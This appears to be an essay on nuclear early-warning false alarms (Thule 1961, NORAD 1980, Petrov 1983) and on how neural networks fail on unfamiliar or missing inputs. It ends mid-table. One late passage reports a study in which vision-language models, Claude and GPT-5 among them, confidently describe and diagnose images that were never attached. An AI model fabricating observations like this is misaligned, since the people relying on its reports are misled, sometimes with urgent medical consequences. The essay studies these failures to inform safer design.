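Headquarters staff, like missile crews in the field, can misread silence. On 24 November 1961, officers at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska lost contact with the missile-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, and with the air defense headquarters in Colorado. They sent bombers to the runways, but the cause was a communications fault. Two later failures began with false data. In June 1980 a chip put false numbers into American warning messages, and in September 1983 Soviet software registered unusual lighting as missile launches. Each fault pushed the system toward nuclear use, but people recognized the error before anyone took an irreversible step.

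### A dead link to Thule

The radar at Thule belonged to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which was designed to detect missiles coming over the Arctic. A second site, at Clear in Alaska, had just begun operating. The system gave about 15 minutes' warning. According to Wainstein and colleagues, SAC's alert bombers could all take off in as little as 11 minutes. If officers spent five minutes finding out why they had lost contact with a radar, some bombers might still be on the ground when the missiles arrived.

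Fryklund (1962) described the morning at SAC in *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, a report for the Washington Star. At 5 a.m., lights on a signal board showed that something was wrong with the radar system. The officers knew that an enemy might begin an attack by destroying the radars. They tried to call the air defense headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered the alert bombers to taxi to their runways and be ready to take off.

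The lines came back after just over four minutes. SAC let the bombers keep moving anyway, and 12½ minutes after Power's order, half its bomber force was ready. Even if Power had launched them, they would have turned back unless they received a "go" word.

The officers had reasons to doubt that this was an attack. Intelligence had seen no Soviet preparations, and the Soviet Union had too few missiles and bombers to win. But SAC had duplicate circuits, which in theory made it impossible for every line to fail at once. This made the silence more frightening, because an accident seemed less likely and an attack more likely.

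The circuits were not fully separate. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes two main routes from Thule, one by submarine cable to Newfoundland and the other by radio links through Baffin Island and Labrador. Both ended at Colorado Springs, which also supplied the data for SAC's display. Fryklund reported that the backup lines "all ran together at one point" and that the trouble occurred there.

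As with the safety subsystems in a warhead, a single shared fault can cancel most of the benefit of a backup. An officer who believes the lines are independent will greatly overestimate the chance that an enemy silenced them.

Accounts differ on what failed. Disaster-Wise's *Defcon Diaries* (2014) attributes the failure to a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs, and says short-wave radio showed that there had been no attack. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* attributes it to a switch belonging to the telephone company AT&T, and says a bomber reached one of the radar sites directly. It also says there were three radar sites, although the one in England did not begin operating until 1963. Fryklund's account is the most reliable because he wrote within months of the event, but the Pentagon would not tell him the exact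 cause.

### Three signals instead of two

When the Thule link failed, the telegraph company Western Union was already building a network that could have helped. Its Bomb Alarm System was designed to detect the flash of a nuclear explosion, which has a distinctive double peak in brightness, according to computer.rip's *Bomb Alarm System* (2022). An official history by NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command in Colorado, says the system began operating on 1 September 1962. It had sensors at 98 locations in the continental United States and at the radar sites at Thule and Clear.

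Engineers put three sensors around each target, far enough apart that two should survive if a bomb destroyed the third. Even the third could send a signal before it was destroyed, because light from the explosion arrives before the blast. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm*, lightning, sunlight and electrical surges did not set the sensors off.

Atlas Obscura's *In the 1960s, Telegraph Poles Were Equipped With Nuclear Bomb Alarms* explains that each sensor sent a constant tone while it detected no explosion, and two different tones in quick succession if it detected one. The most useful feature of this design was that a cut line carried neither signal, so operators could tell it from both normal operation and an explosion.

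| How the line works | What a cut line looks like | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only during an attack | Peace | Missed attack |
| Signal only during peace | Attack | False alarm |
| Different signals for peace and attack | Neither | No automatic error, but someone must investigate |

In 1961 SAC's officers took the loss of normal data as a possible sign of attack, as described in the second row. A warning channel needs a separate state for "broken", because otherwise its users will read a fault as either peace or attack.

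"Broken" means only that the channel cannot provide an answer. An enemy can also cut a cable, and Wainstein and colleagues note that commanders could treat a blacked-out radar as a possible sign of attack. The Bomb Alarm System would still have narrowed the possibilities in 1961. If a nuclear weapon had destroyed Thule, the explosion signal should have arrived before the line went dead. The absence of that signal would have been evidence against a strike on the radar, unless something had already cut the line farther south.

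Wainstein and colleagues call the system "itself fallible and subject to errors and breakdowns". Wentworth passed on a recollection that the B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968 hit one of the system's cables and caused a false report of a nuclear explosion. This is a second-hand story on a Cold War history website, so it is weak evidence. If it is true, either the damage happened to produce the same signal as an explosion or somebody treated a broken line as an attack.

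A designer who adds a "broken" state to a warning system still has to choose what the system does in that state. Engineers at the Savannah River Site, which made material for American nuclear weapons, designed a radiation alarm to be "fail-indicating", meaning that most faults in its own circuits set off a trouble alarm instead of the evacuation alarm. When they simulated the most probable faults in a laboratory, the trouble alarm went off every time. But the trouble alarm also blocks the evacuation alarm, and someone has to reset it by hand. If the instrument developed a fault just before a real radiation leak, workers would hear only the trouble alarm.

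### Twos in place of zeros

By 1980 NORAD was collecting data from satellites and radars, analyzing it and sending the results to SAC, the Pentagon and a backup command post in Maryland. It sent them messages continuously so that operators would quickly notice if a line went dead.

US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that NORAD's line-check messages used the same format as a real attack warning. In peacetime, the spaces for the number of missiles contained zeros, so a fault only had to change a digit to produce a false attack warning.

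A faulty chip in the equipment that prepared outgoing messages randomly replaced some zeros with twos. In the usual binary codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one wrong bit was enough. The equipment could not flag the error because "200 missiles" was a valid message.

*False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, lists three incidents. In the first, on 28 May, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. The second began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, when the display showed two submarine-launched missiles and then quickly 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false reading, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles again. The Pentagon's display later showed 200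 missiles, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly landed already. The American command in the Pacific launched its airborne command post. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the attacks indicated differed from post to post. Above all, the satellites and radars detected no missiles. SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and from a radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles, so they did not depend entirely on NORAD's messages. The lack of detections was reassuring only because the sensors were working, and would have been much less so in an outage like the one in 1961.

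NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. This helped NORAD recognize the error but also kept its staff from seeing what they were sending to everyone else.

NORAD then modified its software to catch the fault and ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause. The error returned on 6 June despite the change, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD switched to a backup computer. An engineering study attributed the error to the chip, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says this 46-cent part "supposedly" caused the incidents. The cause of an intermittent fault is hard to prove, so it was sensible to fix the messages as well as the chip.

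### What NORAD changed

According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, NORAD replaced the blank warnings with standard communications test messages, which contained no missile count for a fault to alter. A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending to the other command posts, and an alarm sounded whenever a real warning went out.

The GAO had found too few software checks on outgoing warnings. NORAD added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender performs a fixed calculation on a message and attaches the result. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. This would catch a digit that changed during transmission but miss one that changed before the sender calculated the result, so NORAD also added programs that traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched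 the original data.

Two other changes put more human judgment into the process. NORAD's commander in chief now had to release every outgoing warning. Previously, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack. Under the new rule, in most conditions, he would first compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors. Both changes made a false alarm less likely, but each added a step that could delay a real warning.

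Better checks on messages do not help if false data enter at the start. On 9 November 1979, somebody accidentally fed a test scenario into NORAD's live computers, which then reported a mass attack. In January 1978, according to Podvig, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East had run its combat computer in training mode for a visiting official without telling his superiors. The resulting alarm showed a missile attack from China and reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command center cancelled it about seven minutes before the predicted impact. In both cases the computers worked correctly on data that nobody had marked as a test. NORAD responded by building a separate test center for $16 million.

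False alarms can also make people complacent. In the 18 months to June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences, about two a week, to evaluate possible missile threats to North America, and none of the threats was a real attack. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of bad data. Nobody could tell from the June incidents, because the officers had only had to recognize false alarms.

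### Unusual lighting

The September 1983 failure did not involve a broken part. The Soviet Union had formally accepted its early-warning satellites for service only the previous December. Their data went to the Serpukhov-15 command center, where a computer analyzed it for signs of missile launches and operators could also see the images from the satellites' sensors.

On the night of 26 September, the computer indicated a launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. These triggered a "missile attack" warning, which went automatically to the next command center. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. But they saw no launches in the picture, and the officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false. An official commission reportedly found later that the software had processed the signal incorrectly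 in difficult lighting conditions.

Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year, and he expected a real American attack to involve far more than a few missiles. He also knew that false alarms happened and that the system was new and unproven.

His judgment was right, but his reasons would not be reliable in every case. An enemy attempting a decapitation strike might well begin with a few missiles, and distrust of a new system would have led him to doubt a real warning too. The visual check was better evidence because it concerned that night's event, although the picture came from the same satellites as the alarm.

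Podvig thinks that other officers would probably have recognized the alarm as false even without Petrov, who is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war. The alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff, which received alarms with some regularity, and Petrov's assessment followed it. Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there was ready to accept the alarm as real or was considering a response. He argues that, at worst, the leadership would have sent the preliminary command, which does not launch any weapons.

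The last point is the strongest, because it rests on how the Soviet command system worked. The claim that somebody else would have caught the error is less certain. Podvig himself writes that almost no documentary evidence about Soviet nuclear accidents exists, so a lack of evidence about the General Staff's thinking proves little. Senior officers would also have had to judge the alarm without hearing the doubts of the person closest to the data.

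A "broken" state that depended on equipment checks would not have helped Petrov, because the checks found nothing wrong. The software would have needed to recognize that the lighting was outside the conditions it could handle. Without that ability, it could only report a launch or no launch. Recognizing unfamiliar inputs is also difficult for neural networks.

American radars had a similar problem in their first year. On 5 October 1960, days after the radar at Thule began operating, the rising moon set off NORAD's highest level of alarm. Staff dismissed it because no predicted impact points followed. According to Air Defense Command, engineers then filtered out echoes from the moon, but electrical interference from passing vehicles caused more false reports. After the engineers fixed that problem, satellites and their fragments set off alarms, and the system had to be modified again.

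Each correction worked, but only for a cause that had already produced a false alarm. The engineers could not list every possible cause, just as Sandia could not test a warhead in every possible accident. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* raises the related concern that, with AI, safety reviews may no longer be able to assume that engineers can test a technology adequately.

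### The alert order that one command center obeyed

Faults can produce false orders as well as false warnings. In the mid-1970s, a technical malfunction sent the command centers of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. The order reached about thirty centers, from the central command post down to individual divisions. One division's center obeyed and put its unit on alert. The others recognized the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure.

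The order only raised readiness, so the unit that obeyed was still far from launching anything. But the incident shows how hard it is to rely on people to filter out a false signal sent to many places at once. If each center had a 97 percent chance of spotting the error, about one in thirty would still miss it.

Another concern is that 29 centers ignored an order sent through official channels. This was good discipline if they had a reliable way to tell that the order was false. But if they just thought an alert was unlikely that day, they might have ignored a real order too, which would have left most of the force unready for the attack that prompted it.

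## How neural networks fail on unfamiliar inputs

Like the Soviet warning software of 1983, a trained neural network produces one of a fixed set of answers even for an input it cannot handle, unless its designers give it another option. For a warning system, it matters whether the answers shift toward "attack", toward "no attack", or in an unpredictable direction as inputs become less like the training data. Researchers have found two seemingly contradictory patterns. In one, the network becomes very confident in a class that its designers did not choose. In the other, its output drifts toward an answer that depends on how often each label appeared in training, which gives designers some control over which way it fails.

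### Scores, confidence and calibration

Suppose a network sorts satellite readings into "attack" and "no attack". It calculates a score for each class, which can be any number, and a standard formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, only the gap between the scores matters:

probability of attack = 1 / (1 + e^−(attack score − no-attack score))

If "attack" scores 1 and "no attack" scores 3, the gap is −2 and the probability of attack is 12 percent. The network's confidence is the probability of the higher-scoring class, here 88 percent for "no attack". Equal scores give a confidence of 50 percent, and a gap of 8 gives 99.97 percent.

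A network is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often the events occur. If it gives each of 100 readings a 12 percent chance of being an attack, about 12 of them should be attacks. *Calibrate* (2022), a paper on analyzing such probabilities, describes overconfidence as predicting a high probability when the true probability is low.

Engineers usually check calibration on examples held back from training. These examples come from the same source as the training set, so a network can pass the check and still give meaningless probabilities for a new type of missile or an unusual sunrise.

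### Confidence that grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the older result, a theorem about networks built from piecewise-linear units, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The most common such unit, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every score is a linear function of the input, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line.

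Multiplying all of an input's numbers by a growing factor moves it along a straight line away from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the input can't return to one it has left, and because there are finitely many, it must end up in an outermost region that goes on forever. There, each score changes at a constant rate as the input moves outward, so the class whose score rises fastest eventually leads by a growing margin.

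For example, suppose in one outermost region the attack score is 0.4 times the distance, and the no-attack score is 2 plus 0.3 times the distance.

| Distance | Attack score | No-attack score | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 27% |
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 50 | 20 | 17 | 95% |
| 100 | 40 | 32 | 99.97% |

The network's confidence rises because it extends the slopes it had at the edge of its data, not because the input has become more like an attack. In another direction, the no-attack score might have the steeper slope, and the network would become just as confident that there was no attack. The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical slopes, but it does not determine which class will score highest. A warning system could therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real attack with high confidence, and which error it would make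 is unpredictable.

Engineers cannot fix this by adjusting the network's output. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that an input has to be further from the training data before the confidence becomes extreme. Rejecting low-confidence answers does not help either, because the answers to these inputs have high confidence.

Hein and colleagues tested the effect by scaling up images of random noise until a network was 99.9 percent confident in some class. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and about 8 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The theorem does not strictly apply to real images, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. But when the researchers cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95 percent confident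 on at least 98.7 percent of the images. A sensor with a maximum reading would therefore not necessarily prevent the problem.

They also tried training networks to spread their confidence evenly over all classes when shown noise. A CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise fell from 83 percent to 10 percent, the lowest possible with ten classes, and its accuracy on normal images did not suffer. But the training did not help with photographs from a related dataset, CIFAR-100, which are a more realistic kind of unfamiliar input. The network's average confidence on them was 76 percent both before and after.

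The theorem covers a smaller share of networks today than it did in 2018, because many now include layer normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such step anywhere in a network keeps its expected output within a fixed bound, however far away the input is. The proof is for infinitely wide networks, but small real networks behaved the same way in their experiments, while outputs kept growing in networks without the step. Changing the type of unit is less useful. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small networks with GELU, a smoother unit common in language models, and the outputs of 14 still grew without limit in both directions.

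Even if the gap between the two scores can never exceed 8, however, the network can still be 99.97 percent confident in the wrong answer.

### Drift toward a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs became less familiar, networks often moved toward giving almost the same answer for every input. That answer was close to the "optimal constant solution", the one answer that would give the lowest average loss (the penalty for errors that training tries to reduce) on the training data if the network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, this solution gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training set.

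The researchers tested this on eight datasets of images and text. They trained some networks on photographs and tested them on sketches of the same objects. They tested others on skin images from patients in a different country, blurred faces, or product reviews by new customers. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small separate model to distinguish it from the training set. The easier the test set was to distinguish, the closer the main network's outputs were to the constant. The pattern held for three loss functions and for two of the main types of network, convolutional networks and transformers.

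Their explanation is that a trained network responds strongly to a fairly small set of patterns. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal gets weaker from one layer to the next. By the last layers, most of what remains comes from the biases, which are fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input. The researchers calculated the output that the biases would produce alone, and it closely matched the constant answer. They also proved a version of this for a simplified type of network.

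One exception was adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to fool the network. These produced stronger internal signals than normal images and moved the outputs away from the constant. An enemy who can influence what a sensor detects could therefore push a network's output in a chosen direction instead of letting it drift toward the constant.

Another exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates toward the constant, as expected, but adding speckled noise raised them. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat rough skin texture as wrinkles. If this is right, the drift toward the constant fails when an unfamiliar input contains a feature that the network relies on. A missile-warning network that had learned to look for sudden bright spots might similarly mistake sunlight reflected from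 clouds for a launch.

### Why the two results differ

The two results mostly concern different inputs and networks. Hein and colleagues proved what happens when the numbers in an input grow without limit. Kang and colleagues used ordinary images and text, whose numbers stay within their normal range while the content changes. Rocha and colleagues accept both findings and add that normalization keeps signals small, while a network with few inputs and no limit on its outputs is likely to diverge. A warning system could receive a reading far outside the usual range, which is closer to Hein's case, or a reading within the normal range of an unusual scene, which is closer to Kang's.

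The drift is also often only partial. Hein's CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95 percent on normal test images and 83 percent on noise. Its confidence moved in the direction Kang and colleagues describe, but full reversion to the constant would have brought it down to 10 percent. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet specify when, or how far, a designer can rely on the effect.

Rocha and colleagues argue that drifting to a constant is in one respect more dangerous than diverging, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number than an absurd one. This concern is well founded for warning systems in particular, because if the constant is a very low probability of attack, the network's output on unfamiliar inputs will look much like its output for an empty sky.

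### How label frequencies could set the failure direction

Suppose 1 percent of the training examples are attacks, and the network uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. If it had to give the same probability of attack, *q*, for every example, its average loss would be

−0.01 ln *q* − 0.99 ln(1 − *q*).

The loss is lowest at *q* = 0.01, where it is about 0.056, compared with 0.69 at *q* = 0.5. A network that drifts toward this constant output therefore drifts toward a 1 percent probability of attack. This would hardly matter when there is no attack. During a real attack of an unfamiliar kind, however, the output could fall from near certainty to 1 percent, and the system would miss the attack.

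Engineers often change these frequencies, because a network can be right 99 percent of the time on such data by always answering "no attack". They may copy the rare examples, create artificial ones or discard common ones until the classes are equal, which makes the constant 50 percent. They can also leave the data alone and change the loss. If a missed attack counts 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the constant is (0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99), or about 91 percent.

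| Training choice | Constant answer | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| 1% attacks, standard loss | 1% attack | Missed attack |
| Classes balanced artificially | 50% attack | Depends on the alarm threshold |
| 1% attacks, missed attacks weighted 1,000 times | 91% attack | False alarm |
| Classes balanced, then probabilities corrected to 1% | 1% attack | Missed attack |

The last row is included because balancing the training data makes a network's probabilities wrong on familiar data too. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular balancing method, reports that models trained on balanced data overestimate the probability of the rare class. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) finds that this problem is worst when the classes are most unequal, and recommends recalibrating the model afterwards on separate data. Recalibration largely solved the problem in its tests on tree-based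 models, but the SMOTE review cites other work in which it did not always succeed.

Recalibration would also change the network's default output on unfamiliar inputs. To correct exactly for a change in how often attacks occur, an engineer multiplies the odds of an attack by the ratio of the true odds to the training odds. If half the training examples were attacks, an output of 50 percent becomes 1 percent when 1 percent of real readings come from attacks, and one in a million when one reading in a million does. This correction would improve the probabilities for ordinary days but, perhaps without the engineer noticing, make the system more likely to miss an unfamiliar attack.

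The number of copies of a rare example to include in the training data looks like a technical detail, but it could set a network's default on unfamiliar inputs, even if nobody intends it to. The default for American bombers was set by a rule that crews turn back if they heard nothing. That rule applied to every such crew, while a network only tends to drift toward its default.

There is some direct evidence that this happens to rare classes. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, studied image networks whose most common class had 100 times as many training examples as the rarest. When the networks accepted an unfamiliar image as familiar, they tended to put it in one of the common classes. They also tended to reject real examples of the rare classes as unfamiliar. Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution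 Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, describe the same two errors, and both groups developed training methods that reduce them. In a warning system where attacks were the rare class, the network would tend to classify an unfamiliar input as "no attack" and to treat a real attack as something it could not classify.

### Making abstention the constant answer

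Kang and colleagues used the drift to make networks more cautious. They gave a network the option of abstaining and trained it to predict the reward for each possible choice: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns an average of

(1 − 9 × 4) / 10 = −3.5,

so abstaining is the best constant choice. In tests on four datasets, these networks abstained more and more often as the images became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers almost never did. They also earned much higher rewards on unfamiliar images. The researchers say that better methods of abstention probably exist, and that their aim was to show how the loss function affects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

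The same rewards would fail in the missile-warning example. If 1 percent of the examples are attacks, always answering "no attack" earns an average reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.95, compared with 0 for abstaining. The network would therefore drift toward "no attack" even though it could abstain. To make it drift toward abstaining instead, the designers would have to set the penalty for a missed attack above 99. The scheme works only if the designers do this calculation with the actual label frequencies.

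### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Designers would not have to rely on drift if a separate detector could recognize unfamiliar inputs and set them aside. Most detectors use the network itself in one of two ways. Some flag an input if the network has low confidence in every class. Others flag an input if its features, the internal numbers the network calculates before it produces its scores, are far from those of the training examples.

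Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither measurement is what a designer needs. Low confidence means that the network cannot clearly assign the input to one of its classes, which is different from the input belonging to none of them. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs might confidently label an airplane as a cat if the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs. A familiar image that shows several objects may also produce low confidence, and a detector may then wrongly reject it.

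The second method fails if the network never learned features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. Given one familiar image and one image of a dog, the detector ranked the dog as less familiar only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

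These failures are common. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with confidence-based detectors, set to accept 95 percent of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images. A warning system with the same error rate would accept most unfamiliar inputs as familiar.

The usual improvements help only in part:

- **Larger models** learn more features, but even the largest one tested, which had trained on images from across the internet, left an error of over 5 percent that no detector using its features could remove.
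- **Ensembles**, which combine several networks and treat disagreement as a warning sign, measure doubt about the labels. As the amount of familiar data grows, the networks come to agree with one another on unfamiliar inputs too.
- **An extra "unseen" class** works for inputs similar to the examples that engineers put in it. A network whose "unseen" examples were cups and skyscrapers recognized bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice.
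- **Training for low confidence** on a set of outside images improved detection in most tests, but cut accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on altered versions of familiar images.

The last trade-off would be a problem for a warning network. The network should still recognize a known type of missile in bad weather, but a detector that rejects everything unusual would reject that input.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs also has mathematical limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that, in general, no method can be guaranteed to get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs, however much familiar data it is trained on. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Two situations may also have the same familiar data but different unfamiliar data. A method that sees only the familiar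 data must produce the same detector for both, even if they require different ones. Some of the impossibility results hold even without overlap.

The theorems do not rule out useful detectors. Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection can be learned, such as when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory highly pessimistic and show that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard, in which the amount of data required may vary from case to case. This is more encouraging for researchers than for a designer who must decide in advance whether there is enough data.

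A new type of missile might not be clearly different from familiar inputs, because from a satellite it could look much like an old missile or a space launch. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would show only that an input was unfamiliar, not whether it was an attack.

### Evidence from current models

Recent tests suggest that larger training sets have reduced these problems without removing them. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that take both images and text, using about 40,000 yes-or-no items. Performance dropped noticeably on these items, which showed common objects that were incidental to the scene or had an unusual form. The researchers selected the items using other image-and-text models that had trouble matching the object to the image, so the test shows that difficult cases exist but does not measure how often a model would meet them. The drop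 in accuracy also does not show whether the errors were mostly wrong yeses or wrong noes.

Unfamiliar inputs are becoming harder to define. Developers of the leading models rarely publish their training data, and Lin and colleagues point out that outsiders therefore cannot check whether a model has seen an input before. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs for this kind of model often measure how well an image matches a set of written labels. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) reports that this measure is brittle under distribution shift, so the detector can become unreliable in the same conditions as the model it is supposed to check.

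Rocha and colleagues also found in 2026 that ensembles can be wrong with high confidence. They trained networks on a mathematical wave pattern and tested them at distant points. The ensembles gave confident wrong answers at points where a model that had learned the exact rule from the training data would have been right. Measuring distance from the data also failed, because it rated those same points as the most uncertain.

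The evidence that designers can choose the default is better for language models. After its main training, a language model is usually trained further on examples of good answers, which is called fine-tuning. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that some of these examples involve facts the model has not learned, and that the answers attached to them shape its later errors. When a question is unfamiliar, the model tends to give the same kind of answer. If engineers attach "I don't know" to those examples, the model becomes more likely to answer other unfamiliar questions that way.

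This is close to setting a failure direction on purpose, and it resembles Kang's finding that a network falls back on what its training rewarded on average. It still depends on the examples, though. Engineers can question a language model to find out which facts it lacks, but they cannot test a warning network this way without recordings of a real attack.

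## How AI models fail when inputs are missing or corrupted

Engineers have long known how to make a dead line recognizable. The Bomb Alarm System used a steady tone. Many industrial sensors use a current of 4 milliamps for the lowest reading and 20 for the highest, so zero current indicates a fault, such as a broken wire.

A neural network cannot distinguish a failed line from a working line with no signal unless its designers build in a way to do so. It usually computes on a fixed number of inputs, so the software must substitute a number for any missing reading. Common choices are zero, an average from the training data, or the last value received before the failure. The network then processes this substitute like any other input.

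### The number that replaces a lost sensor

The substitute can set the failure direction. Suppose a simple network combines a satellite and a radar, each of which reports 1 if it detects missiles and 0 if it doesn't. The gap between the network's attack and no-attack scores is

4 × satellite + 4 × radar − 5,

and the softmax formula turns this gap into a probability of attack. The numbers are invented. The table shows what happens when the radar fails but the satellite works correctly.

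| Radar input | Probability of attack, in peace | Probability of attack, in a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Radar working | 0.7% | 95% |
| Radar lost, software enters 0 | 0.7% | 27% |
| Radar lost, software enters 1 | 27% | 95% |

Replacing a missing radar reading with 0 makes a missed attack more likely, and replacing it with 1 makes a false alarm more likely. With a 1 entered, a single false detection by the satellite would raise the probability of an attack to 95 percent. The last good value would nearly always be 0, because a warning radar detects no missiles on an ordinary day, and the training average would be close to 0 if attacks were rare in the data. The common substitutes (0, the last good value and the training average) therefore all make this network more likely to miss an attack, though an engineer might choose one only to keep the software from crashing.

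Designers can add another input that shows whether the radar is working, which gives the network the equivalent of the Bomb Alarm System's "broken" state. But the network learns to use this input only if its training examples include radar failures.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

The problem is easiest to see in language models that also read images, because they describe what they have supposedly seen. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked such models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 subjects, including chest X-rays, licence plates and satellite pictures. The researchers used another model to check the answers, and counted an answer as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt.

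The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were leading models in late 2025. On average, they confidently described the nonexistent images more than 60 percent of the time. When the researchers added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90 and 100 percent. Gemini 3 Pro gave a count of exactly ninety-eight people for a missing image of a crowd. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a missing microscope slide as kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle.

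The same models detected the missing image more often in their public chat interfaces, which probably have extra safeguards. But the safeguards seemed to stop working when the prompt included the words "Number of attachments: 1". This matters for automated systems, where software may well report an attachment that failed to load.

These errors can favour one direction. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the model diagnosed a disease much more often, and many of those diseases, such as heart attacks and skin cancer, needed urgent treatment. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged the model to find something wrong. In another test, GPT-5 was asked about abnormal findings in a missing chest X-ray and reported clear lungs. A similar model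 used for missile warning could therefore report either a launch or no launch without any data, perhaps depending on how somebody worded the question.

Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the problem. On six widely used tests of image understanding, four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy, on average, when researchers removed the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent. The questions evidently contained enough clues for the model to do this without seeing the X-rays.

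### Why training permits the error

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trace mirages to the way developers train these models. They prove that ignoring the image raises the lowest achievable average loss by the amount of information the image provides about the answer once the question is known. The increase is small when the image adds little to what the question already suggests.

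In the earlier warning example, where 1 percent of the training readings were attacks, a network that ignored its sensors could reach an average loss of about 0.056. Using the sensors could therefore lower the loss by at most 0.056. If half the readings were attacks, using the sensors could lower it by up to 0.69. Training therefore favors using the sensors less strongly when attacks are rare, although a well-trained network should still learn to use them if they clearly predict the label.

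The second part of the explanation is that the training data contain no examples with missing images, so training never penalizes a confident answer when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. People tend to keep and ask about images that show something noteworthy, which would explain the skew toward disease. This is plausible, but the researchers did not observe the process inside the models.

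To fix this, they showed the model each training question four times: with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. They trained it to decline to answer in the last three cases. The table gives averages for four training runs of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image shown | Result measured | Before | After |
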